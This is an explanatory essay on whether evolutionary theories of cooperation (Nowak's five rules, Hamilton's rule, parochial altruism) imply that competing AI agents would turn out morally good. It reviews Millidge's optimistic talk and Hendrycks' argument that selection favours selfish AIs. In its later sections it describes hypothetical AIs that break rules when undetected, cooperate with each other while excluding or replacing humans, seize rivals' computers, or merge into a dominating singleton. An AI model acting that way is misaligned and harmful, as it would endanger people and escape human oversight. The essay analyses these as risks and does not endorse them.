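# Whether evolutionary theories of cooperation imply that competing AI agents would become morally good

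## The question and the game theory behind it

Evolutionary theories of cooperation explain how organisms that compete to survive and reproduce come to help one another. Biologists, mathematicians and economists have worked on them since the 1960s. The theories cover help between relatives, between partners who meet repeatedly, between strangers with reputations to protect, and within groups that compete with other groups. In this literature, cooperation means behaviour that costs the actor something and benefits another, whatever the motive.

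In the last few years, some writers on artificial intelligence have applied these theories to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals on their own. Such agents may one day exist in enormous numbers and compete for computing power, customers and money. Some of these writers infer that competition would make the agents kind, fair and friendly, because competition among our ancestors produced these traits in us.

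In the workshop talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Beren (2026) takes up a fear from the blogger Scott Alexander, that AIs able to copy themselves quickly would compete so harshly that every value unhelpful to reproduction would disappear. Beren replies that humans and their values came out of just such a struggle. In this account, people who form a group become far stronger than individuals who fight one another, so cooperation is a good way to compete, and kindness, friendship and anger at cheats keep a group cooperating. A forum post, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, goes further. It describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor", a state that many different starting points lead to, and treats an AI that pursues its own goal at everyone else's expense as a pathological exception.

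Spelled out, the inference has three steps:

1. Competition selects cooperators. Among many competing agents, those that cooperate leave more copies or gain more resources.
2. Cooperators have values like ours. Agents that selection has made cooperative will hold something like human friendship, fairness and kindness.
3. Such values are morally good, so agents that hold them are morally good too.

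A person can accept one step and reject the next. Beren argues for the first two under stated conditions, and describes the resulting values as recognisable to humans, which is a weaker claim than calling them good. Some writers expect AIs to cooperate with one another and leave humans out, while others deny that selection favours goodness. The mathematics of cooperation bears on the first step, which it supports only under certain conditions.

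### How selection could act on AI agents

Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants leave more copies, or gain more resources, than others. It needs variation (individuals differ), inheritance (new individuals resemble the ones they came from) and differential success (the differences affect how well an individual and its successors do). Genes meet these requirements, but the requirements are not specific to genes.

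AI models already vary and inherit traits. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and others adapt them by further training. Models from the same family share more traits than models from different families. But two "siblings" adapted from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to mutations that are fast and directed, unlike the random mutations of asexual organisms.

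Selection could act on AI agents in several ways. The simplest is copying, in which an operator, or an agent with access to servers, starts more instances of an agent that does its work well and shuts down one that does badly. Selection could also work through the market, when customers choose one company's agent over another's and the company spends the income on running more of it and building successors from it. In retraining, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, towards whatever scored well, and the next version starts from there. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists developers and users discarding and replacing agents, based on how the agents perform once deployed, among the pressures that could matter more in future.

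A more literal kind of evolution is at an early stage. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes small language models that copy themselves with heritable variation. The first model copied itself so well that selection had nothing to improve, so the experimenters deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population.

Retraining differs from textbook natural selection. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three kinds of evolution mathematically. Under Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, so a population adapts only as its better-adapted members multiply. This can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so a good behaviour can spread even if no one in the population had it at the start. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals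 also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, populations adapt fastest under agent-directed evolution and slowest under Darwinian evolution.

Retraining is Lamarckian in the sense that a developer can install cooperative behaviour in a whole line of agents without waiting for it to win out, and can remove it just as easily. Much therefore depends on what the developer measures. Lo and Zhao prove that when developers select variants using a test with the wrong target, more searching only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. A test that could not distinguish helpful agents from agents that merely look helpful would favour both equally.

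It also matters who or what does the selecting. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes a similar distinction and argues that selection alone does not make AIs selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the pressures and on who controls reproduction. The same reasoning implies that selection alone does not make them kind either.

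### The donation game, and why defection wins a single round

The standard model of the problem is the donation game. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay a cost c so that the other receives a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A player who pays cooperates and a player who does not defects. Both quantities are in units of fitness, meaning success at leaving successors, whether by genes or by imitation. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are these:

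| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| You defect | b = 3 | 0 |

If the other player cooperates, a defector gets 3 and a cooperator gets 2. If the other player defects, a defector gets 0 and a cooperator loses 1. Defecting is better by c either way, because nothing a player does in a single round changes what the other player gives. Yet two defectors get nothing, while two cooperators get 2 each. The game is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result for both than mutual cooperation.

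Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, a review by a Harvard mathematical biologist, shows what follows for a whole population. Suppose N individuals meet at random and i of them cooperate. Average payoffs are then:

- for a cooperator, b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- for a defector, bi/(N − 1)

The cooperator's formula has i − 1 because a cooperator cannot receive its own help. In a population of 101 with 51 cooperators, and still with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators average 3 × 50/100 − 1 = 0.5 and defectors average 3 × 51/100 = 1.53. Defectors average c + b/(N − 1) more than cooperators however many cooperators there are, so they multiply until no cooperators remain. Average fitness falls as cooperators disappear, from 2 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects.

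In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and nobody remembers past interactions, competition destroys cooperation. Nowak concludes that natural selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism supports it. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on applying natural selection to AI, likewise holds that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions.

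### Nowak's five rules

Each of the five mechanisms in Nowak's review changes who receives the help, and each sets a threshold that the ratio b/c must exceed for cooperation to evolve. In the running example, b/c is 3.

Kin selection works through relatedness, written r: how much likelier than chance two individuals are to share the trait in question. Full brothers have r = 1/2 and cousins r = 1/8. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. To derive the rule, suppose that each individual has a fraction r of its interactions with relatives who play the same strategy, and the rest with random members of the population, a fraction x of whom cooperate. A cooperator's fitness then simplifies to rb − c + (1 − r)bx, and a defector's is (1 − r)bx. The last term is the same for both. Cooperators do better whenever rb − c is positive,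 which is the condition

b/c > 1/r

known as Hamilton's rule after W. D. Hamilton. Helping pays, in the sense that the trait spreads, because enough of the help lands on others who carry the trait. With b/c = 3, brothers qualify (1/r = 2) and cousins do not (1/r = 8).

Unrelated individuals can sustain cooperation if they are likely to meet again. In direct reciprocity w stands for the probability that the same two players will play another round, so that a series lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Nowak sets tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then repeats the other player's last move, against a strategy of always defecting. Two tit-for-tat players earn b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in all. A defector who meets tit-for-tat collects b once and nothing afterwards. Among tit-for-tat players, then, a defector does worse if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which rearranges to

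b/c > 1/w

With w = 1/2, two tit-for-tat players each earn 4 in total, while a defector earns 3, so cooperation is stable. With w = 1/4, they each earn about 2.67, so defecting earns more.

Help can also come back from somebody else. In indirect reciprocity people help those with a good reputation, and q is the probability of knowing another individual's reputation. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency. Cooperators in this model help everyone except those they know to be defectors. A defector among them still gets help from those who do not know its record, which is worth b(1 − q), while a cooperator gets b − c. Cooperation is stable when b − c > b(1 − q), so

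b/c > 1/q

At q = 1/2 the cooperator's 2 beats the defector's 1.5. At q = 1/4 the defector gets 2.25 and wins.

Network reciprocity needs neither memory nor reputation, only an arrangement in which individuals interact with a fixed set of neighbours. The number of neighbours is k. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out the case where every cooperator pays c for each neighbour to receive b. At each step a random individual dies and its neighbours compete, in proportion to their fitness, to fill the gap with their own offspring. Offspring thus settle next to their parents, cooperators come to live beside cooperators, and much of the help stays inside the cluster. More neighbours mean more payments, and the condition is

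b/c > k

The rule holds for large populations and weak selection, meaning that the game makes only a small difference to fitness. Nowak represents the effect of local competition with a single added term, H = [(b − c)k − 2c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)], which a cooperator gains and a defector loses when the two meet. Cooperators win if H is greater than c. With four neighbours, as on a square grid, H is 0.6 against a cost of 1, and cooperation fails. With three neighbours, H is exactly 1 and neither side has the advantage. Two neighbours, as in a ring, satisfy b/c > k, but the formula for H does not apply there because its denominator is zero.

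Group selection adds competition between groups. Let n be the maximum size of a group and m the number of groups. Individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and their offspring join the same group. A group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and when it does another group dies out. Inside any mixed group defectors reproduce faster, but groups made up of cooperators grow and split faster than groups made up of defectors. When splitting is rare and selection weak, cooperation wins on balance if

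b/c > 1 + n/m

Small groups help cooperation because defectors gain less from their advantage within a group, and many groups help because there is more competition between them. With n = 10 and m = 10 the threshold is 2, and cooperation passes. With only 4 groups the threshold rises to 3.5, and cooperation fails at the same cost and benefit. This rule is a simplification for large m. The fuller version, b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), gives thresholds of 2.25 and 6, which lead to the same results. Migration between groups raises the threshold by the average number of migrants who join a group over its lifetime. In the passing case, one migrant per lifetime would raise the threshold from 2 to 3 and use up the whole margin.

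| Mechanism | Symbol | Rule | Passes at b/c = 3 | Fails at b/c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r, relatedness | b/c > 1/r | r = 1/2, threshold 2 | r = 1/8, threshold 8 |
| Direct reciprocity | w, chance of another round | b/c > 1/w | w = 1/2, threshold 2 | w = 1/4, threshold 4 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q, chance of knowing a reputation | b/c > 1/q | q = 1/2, threshold 2 | q = 1/4, threshold 4 |
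| Network reciprocity | k, number of neighbours | b/c > k | k = 2, threshold 2 | k = 4, threshold 4 |
| Group selection | n, group size; m, number of groups | b/c > 1 + n/m | n = 10, m = 10, threshold 2 | n = 10, m = 4, threshold 3.5 |

When the condition for kin selection, network reciprocity or group selection holds, cooperators do better than defectors in any mix of the two. The conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity only make cooperation evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare defectors cannot displace it once it is common. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c to each of them and gets nothing back, and Nowak notes that always defecting remains stable however high w is. He also points out that the group-selection game has the same structure as the kin-selection game with r = m/(m + n). In the examples above, r is 1/2 with ten groups and 2/7 with four, so 1/r gives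 the same thresholds as before, 2 and 3.5.

Beren explains anger and envy as drives to punish defection, and Nowak agrees that punishment can increase cooperation. But Nowak does not list it as a separate mechanism, because all the models of punishment he knew relied on reputation, networks or groups.

So the first step of the inference, that competition selects cooperators, holds if relatedness is high enough, encounters are frequent enough, reputations are public enough, neighbours are few enough, or groups are small and numerous enough. Copying, merging and verifying software agents could change these quantities a lot. Copying means starting another instance from the same code and weights, so that the new agent begins as an exact duplicate. Merging means that two agents replace themselves with a single agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. Verifying means checking another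 agent's code, weights or internal states, so that nobody has to take its promises on trust.

### Four meanings of "cooperative"

The word "cooperative" slides easily between four meanings, and the inference draws much of its appeal from the slide.

The thinnest is cooperative behaviour, an act that costs the actor something and benefits another. All five rules concern only this behaviour. They compare the payoffs of strategies, and their formulas have no term for the player's motives or feelings. An agent that plays tit-for-tat out of affection gets the same payoff as one that plays it out of calculation.

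Evolutionary altruism is the narrower category of behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises another's. A bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic in this sense. A tit-for-tat player whose partner reciprocates gains more than it gives up over the whole series of rounds, so its cooperation is not altruistic, at least when counted over that series. Reciprocity can therefore produce a lot of cooperation among agents that never make a net sacrifice.

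Psychological altruism means wanting another's good for its own sake. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguished it from evolutionary altruism in *Unto Others* (1998). Either kind can occur without the other. A bee can be an evolutionary altruist even if it wants nothing for the hive. A parent who loves a child for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist but not an evolutionary one, because the care increases the number of the parent's offspring that survive and so doesn't lower the parent's fitness overall.

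The second step of the inference needs something close to psychological altruism, which the rules cannot provide. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that selection strongly disfavoured selfish agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society run by language models. This is evidence about which dispositions survive in that simulation, but not that selection would create them, because the experimenters wrote each agent's moral type into its instructions and had offspring inherit it unchanged.

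Beren fills the gap by assuming that agents cannot work out in every case whether cheating will benefit them. They therefore adopt general prohibitions on things like stealing and killing, and these become their values. Beren also grants that an agent with enough computing power to work out each case might have no values in the moral philosopher's sense.

Moral goodness is a further matter because it depends on whom the concern reaches and how the agent treats everyone else. A gang member may sincerely love his comrades and be willing to die for them, yet rob strangers for a living. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* examines which of the same five mechanisms could sustain cooperation among tumour cells. Those cells meet the definition of cooperators, but their cooperation harms the patient.

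## The view that competition would produce values humans recognise

Beren Millidge gave the talk in San Diego in December 2025 and posted the transcript on his blog the following month. It starts with two possible futures. In "AI monotheism", one system improves itself until it becomes a singleton, an agent with no effective rival. The future then depends on that agent's values, because nobody can hold it in check. In "AI polytheism", no system pulls far ahead, and perhaps trillions of AIs compete, economically or militarily, in some sort of equilibrium. Millidge leans towards the second picture because runaway self-improvement would need returns to intelligence that do not diminish, and most real-world returns diminish.

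### Why scarcity need not make every agent alike

Scott Alexander fears that under Malthusian conditions, in which a population grows until there are barely enough resources to go round, competition would eliminate every value that doesn't help reproduction. He also fears that the survivors would end up identical, since they would all have become the same efficient reproducer.

Millidge answers the worry about sameness with the example of plankton. They live on sunlight, in water that is much the same everywhere, and face about as harsh a competition as exists. Yet the ocean holds a huge variety of them, when one super-plankton should have replaced all the others long ago. Millidge gives several reasons. Improving any one ability brings smaller and smaller gains. An organism has a finite energy budget, so being good at one thing makes it worse at another, which favours specialists. And every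 new species creates openings for others, such as those that can feed on it.

These effects produce frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a variant depends on how common it is. As a type spreads, other species gain more by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. In an invented example, a strain multiplies by 1.2 − 0.4x per generation, where x is its share of the population, while its rivals' numbers stay constant. When the strain is rare, it grows by almost 20% per generation. At a share of one half it stops growing, and above that it shrinks, so it settles at one half and its rivals survive. Millidge compares this to coalition politics, where everybody bands together against whoever is about to take over.

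But frequency dependence can also reduce variety. In the repeated donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and an even chance of another round, tit-for-tat outscores constant defection only if it makes up more than half the population, so whichever strategy is more common drives out the other. The plankton example therefore shows that harsh competition can preserve variety, but not that cooperators would be part of it.

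Organisms can also vary without having values, and Millidge grants that plankton presumably have none. He answers the worry that values disappear by pointing to humans, who he thinks show that a theory on which scarcity destroys every value is mistaken. This is a fair reply to the claim that scarcity always destroys values. But it is weak evidence of how often values would survive competition, because it rests on a single species, and only a species with values could raise the question.

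Millidge also disagrees with Alexander about slack, meaning spare resources that free an agent from constant pressure. Alexander thinks slack lets agents keep values that do not help them reproduce. Millidge thinks it mostly produces drift. Most moves away from an optimum are bad, so agents with slack tend to lose fitness and pick up strange traits that nobody values.

### From drives to moral rules

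Millidge expects competition to produce drives that solve recurring problems. Affection, friendship and love secure help, because an animal survives better if it and its friends help each other. Play and curiosity lead to exploration, because an animal that learns from reward has to try unfamiliar things to discover better options. Anger makes individuals punish cheats. He suggests that envy deserves a better reputation because it works against large differences in power, and an agent far stronger than everyone else has no reason to cooperate with them.

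He sees versions of these drives in pets and other mammals, and notes that cooperation has evolved independently many times. From this he concludes that a world of many AIs might well develop similar cooperation, and perhaps similar values.

There is good evidence that cooperation has evolved repeatedly, but much weaker evidence that friendship has. Dogs and humans are both mammals and inherited much of their emotional makeup from common ancestors, so their affection did not evolve independently. Cooperation did evolve independently in ants and bees, which cooperate intensely without anything most people would call friendship.

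In this account, people learn justice, charity, duty and honour. Humans have innate drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, which work like the rewards in reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), but they absorb far more from their culture than those sparse rewards could teach them. A society that benefits from cooperation has to pass on the habits that sustain it, since nobody is born with them. Each generation states these habits a little more abstractly, until philosophers arrive at utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. Millidge explains liberalism and democracy in the same way, as social technologies that let people with different beliefs work together without fighting, and he thinks a society of AIs might invent something like them.

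Language models learn from the texts in which people wrote these values down. Millidge thinks this makes it easier to give AIs human values, because developers can aim for the shared, cooperative ideals in the texts and ignore the innate drives, which they would have to reconstruct from the neuroscience of dopamine. This gives AIs a second way to acquire recognisable values, by inheriting them from us. It doesn't answer Alexander's fear that competition would strip away whatever values AIs started with, because inherited values last only if cooperation remains advantageous.

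The psychologist Oliver Scott Curry states this idea more formally in *Morality as Cooperation*. He uses the mathematics of nonzero-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be another's loss, to list the distinct problems of cooperation and their solutions. His theory predicts that the solutions humans use are what we call morality. An essay on the forum LessWrong, which ends with *Morality as Cooperation Part III*, uses the same name and tries to derive moral rules that any intelligent agent would have reason to adopt.

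The derivation assumes selfish agents with different goals, all of whom do better over time if they cooperate. For example, one AI might want paperclips and do anything to get them, another might want profit and trade only with willing partners, and a third might protect wildlife without violence. Each begins by judging events by their effect on itself, so killing a competitor is good and killing a valued trading partner is bad. It then looks for general rules simple enough to explain to the others. Finally, it applies a test adapted from Kant, asking what would happen if every agent were free to act in a given way. If everyone could kill whenever it helped them, every agent would find its own goal harder to reach, so the agents adopt a rule against killing, and the paperclip-maker must accept it or face the others together. The same test bars the trader from using blackmail or building a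 monopoly. The list of prohibitions limits itself, because too many rules would also get in every agent's way.

The essayist expects competition to lead to values that include freedom to pursue one's own aims, bans on harm and theft, honesty in negotiation, and punishment for those who benefit without contributing. Agents need not agree on why a rule is good, so long as they accept it. Groups with better moral codes should also outperform others, so evolution could produce the same rules without any reasoning. The essayist proposes simulations to test this.

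The derivation has two gaps. First, the test is whether a rule would be good for the group, and a selfish agent has reason to endorse such a rule while breaking it whenever nobody would notice. The essayist concedes this and says that AIs trained to cooperate only from self-interest could well behave like psychopaths. Second, the test cannot be applied until somebody has decided who belongs to the group. The essayist wants the group to be as large as practical but admits to having no argument for this from first principles.

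### The conditions, and whether AIs would meet them

Millidge doesn't claim that cooperative values evolve everywhere. He lists six conditions for them, and is unsure whether AIs would meet all six.

Agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any individual that tries to dictate to everyone. Gaps between AIs could become very large, but Millidge points out that being more powerful than any one rival is very different from being more powerful than all of them combined. An AI with twice the computing power of its nearest rival still has to contend with ten such rivals acting together. The LessWrong essayist also gives reasons to doubt that a singleton will appear. Several companies have comparable models, and even the many running copies of one model would have to solve a coordination problem before they could take over.

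But the essayist also explains why rough equality could be harder to maintain among AIs than among people. A few weaker humans can overpower the strongest one, and someone who kills a neighbour does not acquire the neighbour's strength, whereas a country that conquers another gains its land, population and industry. An AI that seized a rival's computers would gain strength in the same way, so each victory would make the next one easier.

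Dealings between agents must also be positive-sum, meaning that both sides can come out ahead, as in trade. This depends on what the agents want. Humans want many things at different times, which gives them plenty to exchange. An AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers have much less to offer each other, and because AIs do not die, their conflict could last a very long time. The essayist notes that even rivals with nothing to trade can both gain from peace, because war is expensive. Self-sufficiency also weakens this condition. Countries such as North Korea, or Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, could survive with little outside contact, and an AI with its own power supply and factories might need its neighbours just as little.

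Memory and reputation seem to favour cooperation among AIs more than among humans. When the same agents keep meeting, defecting remains stable if everyone else defects, so Millidge goes too far in calling cooperation the best strategy. He is more convincing when he says that people get away with bad behaviour because others forget it, and that AIs might keep track of one another's conduct indefinitely. In Nowak's terms, q, the chance of knowing another's reputation, would then approach 1, and cooperation could be stable even when the benefit only slightly exceeded the cost.

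Communication matters because diplomacy and large-scale cooperation depend on it. Humans have to compress their thoughts into language, but Millidge expects AIs to pass their internal states directly to each other, which he describes as close to telepathy. He therefore has few doubts that AIs will meet this condition.

The fifth condition is that agents have to guard against defection and deception. Many human values exist for this purpose, and Millidge thinks they would be less useful in a world where cheating was impossible. An agent that cannot be cheated has no need for loyalty or a sense of honour. AIs might come close to making cheating impossible if they could read one another's minds. Cooperation would then be near-perfect and much of human morality would disappear, which he says may be a good thing.

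The last condition is limited computation, because agents that could work out every case would need no general rules. Millidge adds that such agents might find that defecting is never in their interest, and that their society would still have much that we would recognise as civilisation. However, more computing power might not remove the need for rules, because an AI surrounded by equally capable AIs has to predict agents as complicated as itself, and it may need rules of thumb for that just as humans do.

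The last two conditions differ from the others. If AIs have very unequal power or nothing to gain from one another, cooperation may break down. If they can read each other's minds or work out every case, cooperation could flourish while the values that humans attach to it fade. The abilities that make AIs better cooperators could therefore make their values less like ours, which is a problem for the argument that more cooperation would bring more kindness.

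### Why AIs might cooperate better than humans

Millidge suggests that AIs may turn out to be hyper-cooperators, like the Borg of Star Trek, who absorb others instead of wiping them out, whereas he says most writers on AI imagine a hyper-competitor, like the machines in the Terminator films. His reasons include better communication, memory and monitoring, and the lack of a known end to AIs' interactions. When players in a repeated game know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Agents that expect to go on indefinitely don't face this problem. Millidge also hopes that AIs, if they are wiser than humans, will fight fewer wars that leave both sides worse off.

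His main example is the size of empires. Conquered land pays for more troops, who can conquer more land, yet ancient Egypt did not take over the world. A pharaoh had to rely on generals, who might try to take his throne, and officials, who might keep the taxes. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, in which the person who does the work has different interests from the person who gives the orders. An AI could send out a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, which would remove this limit. Millidge therefore expects much larger cooperating units, up to "super-minds" made of many merged minds. He admits that this might lead back to a singleton. He also hopes that a coalition with widely appealing values would attract more members than one devoted to paperclips, as liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

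This hope leads to the tentative advice that developers should make as many AIs as possible well aligned, meaning that their goals fit human interests. Different developers can aim at somewhat different values, provided these overlap. A few AIs that want only paperclips would then face a majority with a strong reason to stop them. The advice fits mathematical models of reciprocity, in which the starting mix of strategies can determine which one wins. It also weakens the original argument somewhat, because competition would preserve good values that people had given the AIs rather than create them.

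### The convergence objection and Millidge's concession

In a LessWrong comment on the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, one reader objected that human values are largely arbitrary even if competition shaped them. Many different innate drives could have led our ancestors to have more descendants, the reader argued, so evolution might have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs solve the problem of walking, but nobody could have predicted either from the problem alone.

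A second commenter agreed that Millidge expects too much convergence, but pointed out that each drive he lists is useful and that evolution had some freedom only in how to build it. The commenter thought that an AI would probably not need a recognisable version of any of these drives to spread through the environments we are likely to see soon.

Whether competing AIs would develop a drive like affection depends largely on how finely the drive is described. Another comment placed affection on a spectrum. At one end, an animal merely associates certain companions with good things, such as food. At the other, it seeks their company through particular rituals, feels better when they are near, and tries to further their interests within limits that its culture sets for friendship. Game theory gives some reason to expect the simpler form among AIs that meet repeatedly, but no particular reason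 to expect the richer one, which is what people have in mind when they worry about human values disappearing. Two companies can work together for decades because of contracts and reputation, without anything resembling friendship. One commenter similarly argued that a world containing only corporations would be dead, even though corporations have identities and reputations and can keep agreements.

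The convergence objection weakens the inference from cooperation to values like ours, but not the claim that competing AIs would cooperate. Millidge conceded some of the objection's point in reply to a different criticism. A commenter had written that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, answering that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but that this depends on the circumstances. He still thought that many kinds of competition might lead to cooperation, but wrote that this cooperation need not include humans or produce the learned rules of conduct that we think of as good.

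The remaining claim is that competition could, under some conditions, produce values humans recognise. Another commenter doubted that even the human precedent was reassuring, because it produced cooperation and goodness among humans of similar power, while other species have fared much worse.

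## The view that AIs would cooperate with one another but not with humans

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, set out this view in 2023 in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the paper that *The Selfish Machine* criticises. He accepts much of the biology that Millidge relies on, including that cooperation made humans successful, and he thinks AIs could gain from cooperating with one another. But he argues that most of the mechanisms that sustain cooperation would not lead AIs to cooperate with humans.

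Hendrycks concludes that selection favours selfish AIs, but he gives "selfish" an unusual meaning: any behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions that kill another male's cubs are selfish in this sense, because the lioness is then ready to mate again sooner. For simplicity, he also applies the word to AIs that are generous to other AIs but not to humans. His conclusion could therefore hold even if AIs treated one another very well.

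He expects competition to push AIs in this direction, because companies and armies that hand decisions to AIs will get ahead of those that refuse, and agents with weak restraints will tend to outperform agents with strong ones. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has the same options as an agent told never to break it, and can also break it when it expects to go undetected.

### Which mechanisms would include humans

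Hendrycks thinks reciprocity will protect humans only while they have something to offer. An AI about as capable as a person might gain from exchanging favours with people, but a far more capable one would gain little. He compares this to how people rarely cooperate with ravens because the birds can do so little in return. AIs could still exchange favours among themselves.

The donation game makes this more precise if the two players can have different payoffs. Let c be what an AI gives up by helping a human, and b what the human's help is worth to the AI. Against a human who plays tit-for-tat, the AI does better by cooperating if Nowak's condition b/c > 1/w holds, where w is again the chance of another round. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the AI gets 20 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Suppose the AI improves until human help is worth only 0.5 to it. Cooperating would then leave it with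 a total of −5, and a higher chance of another round would not help, because b/c is now 0.5 and 1/w is never less than 1.

But a more capable AI might also find it easier to help people. If the cost of helping falls from 1 to 0.1 while the value of human help falls from 3 to 0.5, the ratio b/c rises from 3 to 5, and cooperation becomes easier to sustain. Hendrycks focuses on how little humans will have to offer, but his conclusion also requires the value of human help to fall proportionally faster than the cost of helping humans.

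Kin selection would favour AIs helping other AIs rather than humans, because humans carry so little of an AI's information. Hendrycks remarks that people are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not like AIs to treat them as people treat cows. The comparison is loose, because relatedness in Hamilton's rule concerns the trait under selection, not overall similarity. He also reverses the rule, writing that the cost–benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. Neither problem changes the result. If relatedness r is zero, the benefit b minus the cost c, with b weighted by r (rb − c), is negative however large b is, so kin selection would never favour an AI that made sacrifices for humans.

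Group selection could favor cooperation with humans only if mixed groups of AIs and humans did better than groups of AIs alone. Hendrycks grants that variety improves a group's decisions, so humans might be useful at first. But he doesn't expect this to last, and compares it to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which would not improve its verdicts. He also warns that competition between groups encourages hostility. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous to members of their own troop and vicious towards other troops.

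He also considers whether very intelligent AIs might reason their way to morality. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that humans did something like this when they gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races. Hendrycks replies that this would guarantee our safety only if three premises were all true:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reason can discover which.
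2. The true claims are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know about morality will base their decisions on it, and not on other considerations.

If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 51%. Hendrycks has particular doubts about the second. A utilitarian AI, which aims for the greatest total pleasure, might decide that humans use too much space and energy and replace them with AIs. An AI that followed Kant would not lie to humans or kill them, but it would have no duty to make their lives go well. John Rawls asked people to choose the rules of society without knowing what position they would hold in it, but people who try this rarely consider that they might be an animal, such as a cow. AIs could likewise leave humans out of the agreement. As for the third premise, humans often know what is right and do something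 else.

This shows that moral reasoning is not a guarantee, which is all that Hendrycks claims. But AIs could still treat humans well if the first premise were false. They might have absorbed concern for humans from human writing, as Millidge suggests, even if there are no moral truths to discover.

Hendrycks has more hope for training incentives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and a coalition of AIs and humans that would unite against any agent trying to dominate. He calls the coalition a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Like the alliances that Millidge expects, it would fail against an agent stronger than all the others combined. The AIs in it could also unite against humans, so Hendrycks wants the coalition to depend on people, as coral depends on the algae living inside it. But he expects selection to erode any dependence that humans impose,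 because AIs would work more efficiently without humans.

### Parochial altruism and war

The chimpanzee example suggests that generosity within a group may come with hostility towards outsiders, a combination that Choi and Bowles (2007) call parochial altruism. Their model in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* is probably the best-known model of it, according to *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*.

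Each individual in the model inherits two traits. It is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. An altruist gives up c to contribute b to a shared good, which the n members of the group divide equally. Since b > c > b/n, each contribution helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off by c − b/n. Tolerant individuals gain from peaceful contact with tolerant members of other groups, and parochial ones do not. Within a group, selection therefore works against both altruism and parochialism. Only parochial altruists fight, because the others are not hostile to other groups or not willing to risk death for their own.

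In each generation every group meets another group. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − t₁t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the shares of tolerant members in the two groups. If it does, war breaks out with a probability equal to the difference between their shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups tend to avoid damaging fights. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group wins, it also kills a fraction of the losing group's survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference in shares, and the winners' offspring take the vacant places. Otherwise the war is a draw.

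For example, suppose 80% of one group are tolerant and 10% are fighters, while 50% of another are tolerant and 40% are fighters. Their meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A hostile meeting leads to war with probability 0.3, so the overall chance of war is 18%. If the stronger group wins, three quarters of the weaker group's survivors die.

Choi and Bowles ran the model with 20 groups of 26 members in each generation, a quarter of whom moved to another group. They chose these numbers to resemble human life before about 7,000 years ago. The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In one, most individuals were parochial altruists. In the other, most were tolerant but not altruistic, and wars were rare. The population switched between these states rarely and abruptly, through chance events such as migration and mutation.

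In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war in each generation, less than a third of an estimate based on archaeological and ethnographic evidence, so the result does not depend on an implausible amount of killing. Fighters made a real sacrifice, since a parochial altruist could have expected many more offspring as a different type, even allowing for the greater risk that its group would then lose a war. Neither altruism nor parochialism could have spread without the other.

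This partly supports Hendrycks. Individuals who were generous to their own group and friendly to other groups, as optimists hope AIs will be, were never common for long. But the simulated groups also spent long periods at peace. The members of these peaceful groups were not altruists, and they stayed friendly because peaceful contact benefited both sides.

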